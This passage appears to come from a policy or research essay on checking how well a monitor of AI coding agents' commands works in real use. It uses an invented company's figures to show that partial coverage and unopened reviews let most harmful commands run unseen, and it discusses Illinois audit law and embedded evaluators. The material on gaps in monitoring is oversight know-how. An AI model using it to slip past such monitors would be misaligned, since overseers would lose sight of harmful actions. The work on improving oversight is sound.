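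| 6. Cost | 3% more computing; 280 reviewer-hours in month six | 60 engineer-days for installation, 36 reviewer-hours for training |
| 7. Continuation | 141 of the 150 teams kept it on after the agent's next change of model | Training continues, but feedback stopped after week 10 |
| 8. Data and analysis | Company logs from months one, three and six, counted by team or command; description only | Attendance list and email records, counted by reviewer or week; description only |

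These figures can be used to estimate how often a person looks at a harmful command before it runs. The monitor reads 60% of commands, the live version holds 85% of the harmful ones it reads, and reviewers open 70% of held commands. That gives about 36% (0.60 × 0.85 × 0.70), compared with 90% on the benchmark. The estimate relies on the same kind of assumptions as the invented classifier's 34%, and also assumes that reviewers open harmful commands as often as other held commands.

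Extending the monitor to all 10 million commands might not help. The monitor would then hold 20,000 commands a month, and if reviewers still had time to open only 8,400 of them (42%), the overall figure would stay at 36% (1.00 × 0.85 × 0.42).

The monitor holds 0.2% of commands in real use, twice the 0.1% of harmless commands it held in tests. If researchers could get the rate back to 0.1% without missing more attacks, a monitor extended to all commands would hold only 10,000 a month. Reviewers could open 84% of those, and the overall figure would rise to 71%. A better monitor is therefore part of the remedy for unopened commands, even though they look like a failure of delivery.

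The report leaves out reviewers' opinions of the monitor. A company that wants to know why reviewers skip commands can add a line on acceptability, as long as it separates their views of the monitor from their views of the training. The report also can't show whether the launch programme worked, because there was no comparison group. To find out, the company could send weekly feedback to half of the reviewers, chosen at random.

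An academic paper could complete a version of most lines, but with forecasts and test results in place of records of use:

| Line | What an academic paper can state | What usually only the company can state |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The published parts and settings | Changes for its own products, and the launch programme |
| Evidence of effect | Results on public tests | Results on real commands |
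| Adoption and penetration | Which systems the monitor can run on, and any publicly known users | Which teams use it, and the share of commands it reads |
| Fidelity | How far results fall when researchers remove each part | Which parts engineers kept, and how often reviewers open held commands |
| Cost | Extra computing, and expected false alarms per million commands | Total spending and staff hours |
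| Continuation | Results when researchers change the agent's underlying model | How long teams keep the monitor on |

The academic entry on fidelity could be especially useful. Pinnock and colleagues suggest stating which core components of an intervention people should keep and which parts they may adapt. If the paper had reported that removing the slow second check lowers the catch rate from 90% to 85%, the company's engineers could have weighed that loss against the time saved.

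### Who could collect the actual figures?

Companies can count their own use, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check. Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, could help. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The audits apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts in January 2028, so as of October 2026 no company has to commission an audit.

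According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, so they are likely to count only what those frameworks require. An auditor could approve a monitor that reads 60% of commands if the framework commits the company only to "monitor coding agents", but not if it commits the company to monitor at least 99% of commands. Hunton's summary of what a framework must contain lists internal governance to ensure that the company carries out its safety processes, but no coverage figure.

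CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms were capable of doing the audits. His reply does not address what standard they would use. Counts with agreed denominators would meet part of the objection, because two auditors with the same logs should agree that a monitor read 60% of commands, even if they disagree about whether 60% is enough.

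Lawyers describe the confidentiality rules differently. National Law Review reports that state officials will receive the full audit reports and the public will get redacted summaries. Hunton says both will get summarised and redacted reports. If officials get the full reports, a company could give them exact coverage figures and publish only ranges.

*Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company, could collect figures sooner. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary.

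An evaluator inside the invented company could sit with reviewers for a day and learn why they leave 30% of held commands unopened, which a yearly audit of the logs might not reveal. But an evaluator assigned to judge how dangerous the next model is may have no time to check whether last year's safeguards are still on. Embedded evaluators can publish figures on use only if companies give them access to deployment records and permission to report what they find.
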